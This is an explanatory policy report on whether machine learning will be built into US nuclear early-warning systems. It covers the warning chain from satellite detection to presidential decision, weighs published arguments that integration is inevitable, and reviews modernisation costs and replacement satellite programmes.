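# Will machine learning be integrated into nuclear early-warning systems?

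## What is nuclear early warning, and where could machine learning enter it?

A nuclear early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that a state uses to detect missile launches, judge whether they amount to an attack and report this to its leaders. It is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which also includes the links, command posts and procedures for directing nuclear forces. The United States and Russia run the largest early-warning systems, both with roots in the Cold War. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 alone has more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems. China's network is simpler and has less old hardware, while India and Pakistan keep theirs smaller and closer to their political leaders.

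Since about 2019, analysts have argued that states will probably build machine learning (ML) into nuclear early-warning systems. ML is software whose behaviour engineers fit to example data instead of writing it out as rules. Whether states will do this and whether they should are separate questions, and neither has a single answer, because "early warning" covers a chain of quite different jobs. A program that filters out sun glare and one that estimates the chance of nuclear war next week would both count as ML in early warning. The American chain is the best documented, so it is the example used here.

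### From rocket plume to president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American response to a Russian attack minute by minute. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer and later campaigned against keeping missiles ready for immediate launch. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the procedures in a partly censored 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Hayes concedes that STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, but judges that the basic design still holds.

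The motors of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in such an attack burn for four to seven minutes, and an American satellite detects the heat about one minute in. Infrared sensors on these satellites monitor the Earth continuously, which the military calls overhead persistent infrared (OPIR). The main constellation today is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), and new satellites are on the way. The data go immediately to warning teams at several headquarters.

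Ground stations receive a series of hot spots. Software joins those that seem to belong to one moving object into a track, from which it can estimate a launch point and a heading. The main site for this work is the Mission Control Station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. Some tracks turn out not to be missiles, because jet afterburners give off intense heat, and solar glare, the aurora and interference add noise. These are called false tracks, and most go no further than the warning unit. A false alarm is a mistaken report of a possible attack that travels up the chain of command.

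STRATCOM divides the work into detection (is this a launch or noise?), discrimination (does it threaten the United States or its interests?) and notification (telling the command centres). A foreign satellite launch is detected as a launch but then ruled out as a threat. Each job has its own rate of mistaken reports, which the military can adjust but which, according to the instruction, "can never be eliminated". In practice, somebody has to set a threshold, and a higher one means less glare is reported as missiles but may miss a dim or briefly burning missile.

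The military has made opposite trade-offs between speed and certainty for different users. Commanders in a war theatre, whose troops may have very little time to take cover, want the fastest report and accept more false ones. Warning of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". Hayes finds that word throughout the instruction and thinks the demand is unrealistic, since real-world information is usually degraded. Both kinds of warning use the same satellites and ground station.

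Next, the warning unit, a Space Force formation named Mission Delta 4, makes its judgement. Its crews work around the clock and combine feeds from satellites and radars, including some from posts in Britain and Greenland, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) describes minutes turning into seconds on the operations floor at Buckley once tracks begin to fill the screens. Hayes says a quiet shift there involves between six and twenty missiles, while a day of war in Ukraine or the Middle East can bring hundreds.

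Releasing a report of a missile that does not exist is a "false report", and failing to report a real one counts as "mission failure". To guard against accidental releases, operators sending theatre warnings in peacetime must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis, when a mistaken message would do the most harm, the site commander may drop the second action.

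By minute four, the teams at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, must first rate their confidence in a threat to North America as none, medium or high. NORAD's commander is responsible for assessing an attack on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies elsewhere, and STRATCOM reports for any regional commander who cannot.

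On Blair's timeline, if confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. Around minute nine or ten, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and possible responses. The president is therefore already on the line when ground radars pick up the missile in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. Computers then refine the predicted impact areas.

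The conversation with the president is a series of conferences. Hays (2026, not the Hayes mentioned earlier) describes them in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The first sessions assess the warning data, a missile attack conference follows, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among the participants. They describe and assess the attack, the STRATCOM commander explains the options, and the president alone decides. Blair notes that senior advisers have sometimes failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Few warnings get this far. Hayes, drawing on a 1985 naval thesis, reports that lower-level conferences rose steeply after the late 1970s, but only six of them led to a threat assessment conference.

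In Blair's timeline, the president has to choose by about minute 17. The order goes out by minute 20, crews authenticate it by minute 22, and American ICBMs leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

That leaves about seven minutes for deliberation between the briefing and the decision. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, while Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, gives less than 20. Much of the difference arises because Higgins counts from the detection of the launch.

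*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, raises a different objection. It argues that the president and advisers move back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing options, rather than following a fixed sequence from alarm to launch. In this account, a nuclear strike is possible but not the default.

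Submarine-launched missiles leave less time for warning and decision because submarines can fire from much closer. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for a submarine-launched one. Radars on the American coast can detect such a missile early in its flight, but the whole process, including the conference, still has to fit into a fraction of the half-hour. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

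### Two kinds of sensor

The radar step matters because of a rule called dual phenomenology. In the official wording, quoted by Chambers and colleagues, confirmation must come from "two independent information sources using different physical principles", usually infrared and radar. Sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor produces no radar echo, and whatever confuses a radar is unlikely to glow like a rocket motor at the same time and place. If each sensor errs rarely and from unrelated causes, both will almost never err together.

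Two infrared satellites that observe the same plume from different angles do not meet this standard. This "stereo" coverage helps locate the missile in three dimensions, but both satellites rely on the same physics to detect it.

Accounts differ on how early the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, and Hays suggests that SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president. Most likely, the rule governs the judgement that a threat is real, as Chambers and colleagues describe, and does not delay the first telephone call.

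They list two further checks: human analysts first interpret the data in light of the international situation, and after the sensor test a conference compares independent sources. These checks are needed because dual phenomenology tests only the sensors, not the systems that process their data. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from those systems, the first from a test scenario and the second from a faulty chip in the warning computers. A machine-learning program that handled both data streams would also come after the sensors, so dual phenomenology would not test it.

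### Why both kinds of error cost so much

Launch on warning is the option to fire nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. Lewis calls this option "launch under attack", while Hays uses that term for a launch after the first detonations and calls launching before them "launch on tactical warning". A state can also ride out the entire attack and retaliate afterwards.

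The option to launch on warning exists mainly because of missiles in silos. Bombers can take off and submarines can hide, but an ICBM in its silo can escape an attack only by being launched. Documents at the National Security Archive (2019) trace the idea to the 1960s. According to a 1968 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote launch on warning into the war plan.

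This option gives the president a deadline for acting on a warning. A president who believes a false alarm may fire at a country that has not attacked, and Lewis stresses that nobody can countermand the order afterwards. If the warning comes too late or not at all, an attack may destroy the silos and perhaps the president's means of commanding the remaining forces.

By contrast, a state that has firmly decided to ride out any attack would learn that an alarm was false when no warhead arrived, and its submarines at sea could still respond after a missed attack. Both errors would still be grave, but their consequences would not depend on what a few people concluded in 15 minutes. Changing the detection threshold reduces either false alarms or missed attacks at the expense of increasing the other. Reducing both requires better sensors or better interpretation of their data.

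Chambers and colleagues think the danger of a mistaken launch is smaller than critics such as Blair believe. Successive administrations have kept the option to launch before an attack lands, but their policy has been not to rely on it. The submarines and bombers would survive a small strike, so the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive and apparently successful attack on American nuclear forces. Staff identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision. Chambers and colleagues worry more about leaders misreading events during a war. They also want to keep the option, because an adversary that cannot count on destroying the silos has less reason to attack them.

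Their argument makes the worst case seem less likely but no less severe. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a president is not confident enough to act in time. Any change to the warning chain, including the use of ML, has to be judged by its effect on both risks.

### Written rules and learned rules

Computers have sorted warning data for decades. Saltini and colleagues describe software that classifies and escalates alerts using preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call this "rule-based AI," which identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes both to human operators for validation. A programmer might write a rule that raises an alert if a hot spot stays above a certain brightness for ten seconds and its path fits a ballistic curve. Anyone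 with access to the code can read the rule and work out why a given track triggered it.

With ML, engineers train a model instead of writing that rule. They collect thousands of recorded tracks that analysts have labelled as missile, aircraft or glare. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until its outputs match the labels, and engineers then test the model on tracks that were not used in training. Deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress, passes the data through many layers of these numbers. It can pick up combinations of brightness, timing and movement that no programmer would think to write down. However, the reason for any one output is hard to trace because it is spread across all those numbers.

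Mishra and Reiner observe that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow, predict and verify. They link this preference to determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Determinism does not fully separate rule-based software from machine learning, since engineers can freeze a trained model so that it is deterministic too. The practical difference is that an engineer can read a written rule and say in advance how it will treat a track unlike any before, but has to run a learned model on such a track to find out.

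The label "AI" often covers both kinds. Higgins writes that AI already plays a role in early warning, through systems that monitor airspace and track threats, but these systems could use a learned model or a much older type of software.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are ML systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them summarise, answer questions and write. They are better suited to reports and briefings than to infrared tracks. Saltini and colleagues describe arrangements under which researchers at American nuclear-weapons laboratories test these models.

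### Five places where machine learning could enter

The chain offers four places for ML within early warning and one beyond it. The examples below are hypothetical, figures included.

| Stage | Example of an input | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering tracks | The position and brightness of one hot spot over 40 seconds | "Missile, 97%", or "solar glare, discard" |
| Combining sensors | An infrared track from a satellite and a radar track from Greenland | One merged track with a launch point, an impact area and the probability that both sensors observed the same object |
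| Assessing an attack | Thirty merged tracks, their impact areas and the alert status of Russian forces | "High confidence: attack on the missile fields in Montana and North Dakota" |
| Predicting an attack before launch | Six weeks of images of missile bases, submarine departures and intercepted signals | "Chance of a launch within 72 hours: 2%, up from 0.1%" |
| Launch authority | The attack assessment and the list of strike options | An authenticated order to fire |

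Whether machine learning will be integrated depends on the stage of early warning. Filtering is closest to what computers already do. Real rockets and missiles fly often enough to supply training examples, and a crew can check the tracks the filter keeps. But if the filter discards a real missile, nobody may ever look at it. Such a filter would most naturally run in the ground software that processes the satellite data, which the Space Force is replacing under a programme called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution).

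Combining sensors also has a precedent. Mishra and Reiner point to Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. In missile warning, however, merging data could weaken dual phenomenology, the practice of checking a warning against two independent kinds of sensor. If a model has learned to classify a faint radar return as a missile whenever the infrared track strongly suggests one, the radar no longer provides independent confirmation. Designers could avoid this by keeping the two data streams separate until each has produced its own result.

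Assessment requires more than pattern recognition. Analysts are supposed to weigh context, because the same thirty tracks may mean something different in the third week of a war than on a calm day. A model could train on simulations and exercises, but Higgins points out that there are no data from an actual nuclear conflict.

Prediction before launch works on a longer timescale, of days or weeks. Chambers and colleagues recommend better "pre-tactical warning", the recognition of signs that an adversary is preparing to strike, because it would give leaders time to think before a launch. Higgins expects AI to help with such forecasts. Elsewhere in the warning chain, radar can confirm the detection of a missile's plume, but there is no direct equivalent of this check for a forecast of intentions.

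Early warning ends when leaders receive their report, so it does not include launch authority, which in the United States belongs to the president. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would remain "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president on nuclear use (reproduced in Hays). A human in the loop must approve a step before the system carries it out. Because the promise covers "informing" decisions, it applies to early warning as well. But a person can approve a step that a learned model has prepared, so the promise allows ML at every stage before the order itself.

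## What is the argument that machine learning will be integrated?

One explicit version of the prediction comes from Peter Rautenbach's *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (2022). He wrote it as a research fellow of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, mainly for philanthropists who want to reduce nuclear risk. Most of it concerns what could go wrong once ML is part of NC3, and only a few pages cover the claim that states will integrate it. He applies that claim to the United States, Britain, France and Israel, though nearly all his evidence is American.

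Rautenbach does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. American NC3 is ageing, and the government is paying to replace it.
2. Senior officials have expressed interest in using AI in the replacement.
3. Early warning is central to NC3, and its data are becoming harder for people to judge in the few minutes they have.
4. ML is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, and it does not get tired or bored.
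5. Rival states are investing in AI, and no state wants to fall behind.
6. It is therefore "feasible and even probable" that states will integrate ML with early warning.

Most of these premises are reasons why a government might want ML in its warning system. Only the premise about official interest bears on what officials intend to do, so the argument depends heavily on it.

### What the premises rest on

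Few dispute that American NC3 is old. Rautenbach dates its last major update to the 1980s and cites an Arms Control Association figure of more than $70 billion for modernising command, control and early warning. That total covers equipment of every kind, so it does not show how much, if any, will be spent on ML.

As evidence of official interest, Rautenbach first quotes General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM: "I think AI can play an important part." Rautenbach took the quotation from *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019), but it originally comes from a 2018 interview in Breaking Defense, a defence news site. Hyten had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the requirements for the next generation of NC3, and the reporter asked how AI would affect it. Hyten immediately added that "anything to do with the nuclear enterprise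 has to have people". The reporter thought this the more important point, but neither Rautenbach nor *The Real Value* quotes it alongside the remark. The full answer is more guarded than the half that analysts have repeated, though the two halves are compatible, since people could be in charge of a warning system that contains a great deal of ML.

The other statements are weaker. The director of STRATCOM's NC3 Enterprise Center, Hyten's lead for the modernisation, said that the workforce needed more AI and machine-learning scientists, along with systems engineers, computer engineers and cognitive scientists. An organisation might hire machine-learning scientists to build ML into warning systems, or to check contractors' claims about it. Rautenbach also cites James Mattis, a former defense secretary, on how AI could change warfare in general. A shorter article from the same year, *On Integrating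 Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022), quotes a promise in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review to adopt new technologies for "information display and data analysis". Rautenbach concedes that the passage does not mention AI directly and that public statements on the subject are sparse.

The discussion of risks in his longer report contains better evidence. It quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of NORAD and the officer in charge of early warning, as saying the military had to get away from the "human in-the-loop". Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), report that O'Shaughnessy made this case to Congress in February 2020 for nuclear missile detection in particular. He wanted people "on the loop", supervising a process that runs at machine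 speed rather than approving each step.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more cautious, telling Breaking Defense (2019) that nuclear command called for great care because of "the immaturity of technology today". Since Rautenbach wrote, officials have become more open about their interest, so the premise that they are interested is better supported now than it was in 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, General Cotton said in 2024 that his command was exploring "all possible technologies" for modernising NC3, and that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* describes Air Force and Space Force officials who expect AI to have important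 roles in nuclear command, with people in or on the loop.

Rautenbach relies largely on Hruby and Miller to explain why early warning is difficult. Warning systems have to follow several objects at once and tell one type of vehicle from another, and hypersonic missiles make this harder because they manoeuvre and ground radars detect them late. Rautenbach adds that the work is both taxing and boring, and that people handle this combination badly.

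His evidence that ML would help is thinner. He quotes Page Stoutland, who wrote in a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that learned algorithms might discriminate better in radar applications, which "could in principle" mean fewer false alarms. Rautenbach also describes at length the ways ML fails, including with inputs unlike its training data, and a nuclear attack would be an obvious example of such an input. These failures are compatible with his prediction, which only requires officials to believe that ML works well enough, and they could be wrong. But if its faults are as serious as he thinks, competent testers should find some of them, which would make adoption less likely.

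The evidence on rivals is mostly about AI in general. Rautenbach cites the $850 million that the US government proposed for its American AI Initiative in the 2020 budget, and China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, at a cost in the tens of billions. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) describes the United States, Russia and China as pursuing AI and, "in parallel", modernising their nuclear forces, but this does not show that they are integrating AI into those forces. Hruby and Miller offer more specific evidence, reporting what they call initial indications that China might use AI to improve its early warning, though they stress how little either China or Russia has published.

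### From interest to installation

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion depends on further assumptions. One is that money for military AI will be spent on NC3. Hruby and Miller found no nuclear-related work in the published research priorities of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They suggest that AI is moving more slowly into nuclear systems than into other military ones, "or perhaps more covertly". Because the work may be covert, a public list cannot settle whether the money reaches NC3. A general AI budget cannot settle it either, and secrecy is no reason to assume that the hidden part of the programme is large.

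The argument also assumes that interest leads to a programme. After a general's remark, a working system would normally still need a written requirement, a budget line, a contract, a series of tests and a decision to put the software into service. Rautenbach's evidence includes none of these steps. Reiner and Wehsener, his source for much of it, acknowledge that none of the designers of the next-generation architecture they spoke to said that they intended to integrate deep learning into the systems under discussion.

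Rautenbach also takes from Reiner and Wehsener, at least in substance, the figure that ML could go into 39 percent of NC3 subsystems. This number is easy to overinterpret. They identified 99 NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing experts in AI and in NC3, judged about 39 percent of them to be "plausible candidates" for deep learning. They then estimated that more than 93 systems might be involved across the whole of NC3, which is 39 percent of 240, the highest total they mention. Their lowest total, 107, would give about 42. The 99 systems are also only the publicly known ones, and there is no particular reason to think that the secret ones resemble them.

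More importantly for early warning, the examples they give are radio terminals, submarine radio rooms and satellite communications. The count excluded space systems, which include infrared warning satellites. Reiner and Wehsener consider many space systems prime candidates for deep learning, but the 39 percent is not evidence for that.

Rautenbach treats the importance of early warning as a reason to expect investment, but it is also a reason to choose something other than ML. Hruby and Miller cite an argument by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green that AI in nuclear systems will probably be rule-based because the consequences of failure are so high. A government could accept all of Rautenbach's premises about age, workload and rivalry and still respond with better sensors, faster computers and more written rules, which would leave ML out of the warning chain altogether.

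Reiner and Wehsener give a reason that Rautenbach does not, which is that defence contractors make their living by integrating whatever technology they can. This may be the most persuasive reason, because it does not depend on any general's enthusiasm and applies to a long series of small software upgrades as much as to one large decision. But it is strongest for upgrades that attract little attention, as a new filter for solar glare might. It is much weaker for software that advises NORAD on whether an attack is under way.

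Rautenbach treats forecasting an attack before launch separately and more tentatively, saying that militaries could pursue it or may already be doing so. One precedent is a Soviet program of the early 1980s, in which some 300 operatives watched 292 indicators of a Western first strike and a primitive computer system used their reports to calculate whether the Soviet Union should strike first. A more recent one is RAID, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to predict an enemy force's movements up to five hours ahead. These precedents show that militaries have wanted such forecasts, but not that they have found them good enough to rely on.

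Participants at SIPRI workshops in 2020 doubted that any state would launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the basis of an algorithm alone. They expected leaders to wait for early-warning sensors to confirm the algorithm's forecast. Rautenbach is less sure. He writes that leaders may be impatient in a crisis and may come to trust the machine almost implicitly, and that waiting for confirmation would defeat the purpose of having a forecast. The last point seems wrong, because a forecast is useful even if it only prompts officials to look harder, disperse bombers or telephone the other side.

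Rautenbach states his conclusion with varying confidence. He writes that ML in early warning is "feasible and even probable", that modernised NC3 will incorporate ML, and that one should "at the very least" assume that officials are exploring the idea. Given what officials have said, it is close to certain that they are exploring it. The claim that modernised NC3 will incorporate ML goes well beyond his evidence. "Probable" is reasonable for the simplest jobs in early warning, where ML would replace an older filter and crews could still check much of what it does, but doubtful for the rest.

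### Why not simply refuse?

Rautenbach lists "Do not integrate AI with Nuclear Command at all" as an unsatisfactory solution. He accepts that refusal would do a great deal to prevent accidents caused by ML. His main objection is that it will not happen, because the pressures to integrate are too strong and the US government is very probably pursuing some integration already. He also thinks refusal would give up benefits. Better early warning could reduce the danger of a mistake, and ML could keep communications working in a crisis and defend nuclear networks against cyberattack. He suggests that defenders may have to use AI if attackers do. If one state abstained while others went ahead, the imbalance might itself encourage a crisis.

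The main objection concerns whether integration will happen, and the others concern whether it should, so they need separate answers. The main objection can be no stronger than the prediction that integration will happen. It is also somewhat circular, because governments could make that prediction false by refusing. If everyone who might argue for refusal decides that integration is inevitable, it becomes more likely. Rautenbach partly acknowledges this. He sees value in criticising a policy that looks inevitable, and compares it to campaigning against missile silos, but he would not advise a donor to fund it. "Unsatisfactory" is therefore partly a judgement about where a grant would achieve most.

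The benefits of ML come from different systems, so a government could use it to defend its networks and still keep it out of attack assessment. Lin (2025), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, separates lower-risk from higher-risk nuclear uses. Lower-risk uses include minimal stakes and enough time for people to review the result among their features, and assessing an incoming attack meets neither condition. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published a rejection of a 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand", an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the response. Someone could agree with that rejection and still want a better filter for sun glare. Refusing ML only at certain stages is much harder to dismiss as unrealistic than refusing it altogether.

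### Other claims that integration is inevitable

Several experts have put Rautenbach's prediction more strongly. Hruby and Miller write in their summary that the implementation of AI in nuclear-weapon systems "appears inevitable". They name NC3 and autonomous weapons as the two most likely areas in the near term (up to five years) and the medium term (five to ten years). They published in August 2021, so the near term is now over and the medium term ends in 2031.

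The body of their study is more careful. They write that states will inevitably *explore* AI for these systems, and that some states will *consider* it and will probably go ahead when the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. They say they hypothesised most of the applications from general knowledge of AI and nuclear systems. Within NC3, they expect well-resourced states to begin with cybersecurity and decision support, including some decision support in early warning. They are more hesitant about AI combined with large new sensor networks, and do not expect the full range of abilities for tracking hypersonic missiles soon. Their definition of AI also includes rule-based software, so their forecast could come true without any ML in early warning.

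Reiner and Wehsener rely on a broad definition too. They argue that AI will be integrated into American NC3, if only because it already has been to varying degrees, and they point to the automation of Cold War warning systems. This is true, but it makes the prediction trivial. Vincent Boulanin, lead author of a 2020 SIPRI study, said that the question was "not if, but when, how and by whom" states would adopt recent advances in AI for nuclear purposes. He added that any answer could only be speculative, because nuclear-armed states had not been open about their plans. SIPRI was giving more room to the obstacles by 2024, when its *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* included unreliable output among the factors that could limit or slow adoption.

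The claim reached a wider public in 2025, when *Wired* reported that nuclear experts considered the combination of AI and nuclear weapons inevitable. The journalist Matthew Gault, who wrote the report, says in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* that he spoke to "the dozen or so people" behind the claim, who told him that integration was inevitable and had probably begun. He interviewed them that July in Chicago, at a meeting where nuclear specialists briefed Nobel laureates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) puts the attendance at about 20 laureates and 60 experts over three days.

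The dozen conversations are a small and unrepresentative sample, since they all took place at one conference, among people who had come because they worry about nuclear war. Gault's main example is Mallory Stewart, who had been responsible for arms control at the State Department under President Biden. She regarded the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as settled but, like many of the others, was less sure what that meant. Her view is informed and is some evidence of what former officials expect, but it gives no reason to think machine learning is more likely to be integrated at one stage of early warning than at another.

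All these people do agree, but only on a very general statement. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* makes a more definite forecast than most. It predicts that machines will largely take over the assessment of enemy moves and intentions, while people keep the final authority to launch. This forecast is more useful because it could turn out to be plainly wrong.

### What would make the prediction true or false?

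The prediction comes true if crews on duty use software fitted to data and that software contributes to missile warning itself. Rule-based programs do not count, because they have been in early warning for decades. Neither does a laboratory trial, or a model that runs alongside the real system without informing crews. Rautenbach gives no firm deadline and says integration might come "in future years", which could never be proved wrong. But he also expects it to take many forms "over the next decade", so the end of 2032 is a fair deadline.

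| Stage | The prediction is true if, by the end of 2032 | The prediction is false if, at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering tracks | A learned model sorts live tracks in the ground software that warning crews use | The new ground software is in service and still sorts tracks by written rules |
| Combining sensors | A learned model decides whether an infrared track and a radar track are the same missile, and crews rely on the result | Warning centres still match tracks by written rules, and learned models merge data only in other systems, such as air surveillance |
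| Assessing an attack | A learned model's output helps to set the confidence rating that NORAD and STRATCOM give in the first minutes | Crews set the rating without learned models, which appear only in exercises or research |
| Predicting an attack before launch | Staff regularly brief leaders on a learned model's estimate that a nuclear attack is coming | Such models remain in research and war games, or agencies have tried them and given them up |

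Each row should be judged separately, because a learned filter at Buckley would confirm the prediction for filtering but leave it as uncertain as before for the assessment of an attack. Integration is also easier to confirm than to rule out. One contract, test report or piece of testimony could show that a learned model is in service, but the lack of any mention in public documents is only weak evidence that none is, particularly at the more secret stages.

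It will be hard to say whether some cases count as integration. In 2020 Hyten, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that NC3 and JADC2, the planned command network for conventional forces, would have to inform each other. Hruby and Miller report a wide expectation that JADC2 will use AI. A learned model in the conventional network might label a launch, and the label might appear on a screen in a nuclear warning centre, even though no one had installed ML in the early-warning system itself. This should count as integration if the crew's procedures allow the label to affect their judgement, regardless of which budget funded the software.

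## How does modernisation create a demand for machine learning?

Rautenbach argues that American NC3 is old and that the government is paying to replace it. This is the easiest part of the argument to check, because the law requires public estimates of what nuclear forces cost. The connection between replacing old satellites and using machine learning is less obvious. The usual explanation is that new satellites will collect more data than crews can read, and that new software will make a learned model easy to add. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence for the most important step, which is that more data will create more work for people.

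### Ageing equipment

In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), the missile-warning constellation that preceded SBIRS. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the first of 23 DSP satellites went up in 1970 and the last in 2007, and that a component failure ended the service of the last one launched in 2008. The two retired satellites took part in a military exercise in early September before operators moved them to a graveyard orbit.

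The radar network has even older origins. Hays dates the design of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the first American chain of such radars, to the mid-1950s. Later radars, called phased arrays, steer their beams electronically. Hays also notes that many parts of NC3 are analogue and that the military is only now converting them to digital. Spare parts for equipment this old run out and the engineers who understand it retire, so copying an old system exactly can be harder than building a modern substitute.

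NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization* similarly describes the current programme as the first significant upgrade of American nuclear weapons systems in nearly 40 years, and today's technology as the most efficient way to carry it out. NTI expects machine learning to provide "some essential functions relevant to nuclear decision-making" once the work is complete. But it illustrates machine learning with a tool for planning nuclear options, and early-warning modernisation with a more advanced sensor.

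Early warning also began moving to digital equipment long ago, and computers were already causing false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The change from analogue to digital therefore explains less of the demand for machine learning in early warning than elsewhere in NC3. The argument that modernisation creates this demand in early warning has to rest mainly on the new satellites and the software that handles their data.

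The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimates that NC3 and early warning together will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Early warning accounts for $78 billion of this, including $6.7 billion in 2025. Of the $154 billion total, $79 billion is for modernisation and the rest is for operating and maintaining the systems.

The $154 billion is 32 percent more than CBO estimated two years earlier. Little of the increase comes from the newer estimate covering a later ten-year period, since costs in the eight years common to both estimates rose by 31 percent. CBO attributes the growth largely to modernisation programmes that are expanding or have firmer plans. It names new command aircraft, communications satellites and constellations for missile warning and tracking, but no ground radar.

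Even so, the figures leave out some of the cost. CBO counts only half the price of the low-orbit warning satellites, because they also serve missile defence. It assumes that each programme stays on budget, and makes a separate allowance of $129 billion for overruns across all nuclear forces. CBO also worked from plans the Pentagon submitted in March 2024, some of which the Space Force has since changed.

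### The replacement satellites

The direct successor to SBIRS is Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, or Next-Gen OPIR. *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) describes a plan for four satellites, citing a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two of the satellites are expected to cost $9.5 billion and would go into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. A satellite at that height circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over roughly the same region. It can observe a large part of the globe but has a poor view of the far north. The other two, expected to cost $5.9 billion, would cover the north from highly elliptical orbits.

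ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, lists three geosynchronous satellites, probably based on an older plan. It reports that the Space Force requested $1.5 billion for Next-Gen OPIR research and development in fiscal 2027, up from $1.4 billion in fiscal 2026.

The first geosynchronous satellite is late. Raytheon delivered its infrared payload in August 2024, 13 months behind schedule, which used up most of the programme's spare time. The satellite could still have flown in 2025, according to Albon, but the launch schedule was full, and the Space Force postponed the flight until at least March 2026. SpaceWar's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next-Gen OPIR Sensor* reports that both payloads have since arrived and that the first satellite is complete. On 1 October 2026 Albon described the Space Force as preparing to field its new generation of satellites, which suggests that this one had not yet launched.

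Rockets are also scarce, since only SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA) have rockets certified for the most sensitive military launches. The Vanguard USA's *ULA sets Nov. 13 Vulcan return to flight with Amazon Leo* (2026) explains that ULA's Vulcan rocket had been out of use since a booster problem on a military mission in February. Jewett's *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch* (2026) reports that Vulcan suffered another anomaly when it flew again on 15 November, carrying commercial satellites. Neither report connects these problems to a particular warning satellite, but losing Vulcan makes a full launch schedule harder to clear.

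The polar satellites may never fly. OKDiario's *Northrop Grumman delivers a missile-warning sensor* cites the official budget table, which shows $436.5 million for them in fiscal 2026 and no money requested for fiscal 2027. The Space Force argues that satellites in low and medium orbits will cover the poles instead. The House Armed Services Committee disagreed and authorised $415 million in its version of the annual defence bill, although an authorisation does not itself provide the money. The contractors have continued their work. BAE Systems (2026) delivered sensor hardware in May and said it expected launches in 2028 and 2030.

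The low-orbit satellites belong to the Space Development Agency (SDA), a part of the Space Force that buys satellites in large batches. Its Tracking Layer will fly below 2,000 kilometres. Albon describes the planned constellation as hundreds of small satellites. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the 35 billion plan to track hypersonic missiles from space* puts its price at 35 billion. Another branch of the Space Force is buying a constellation for medium orbit, between the low satellites and the geosynchronous ones.

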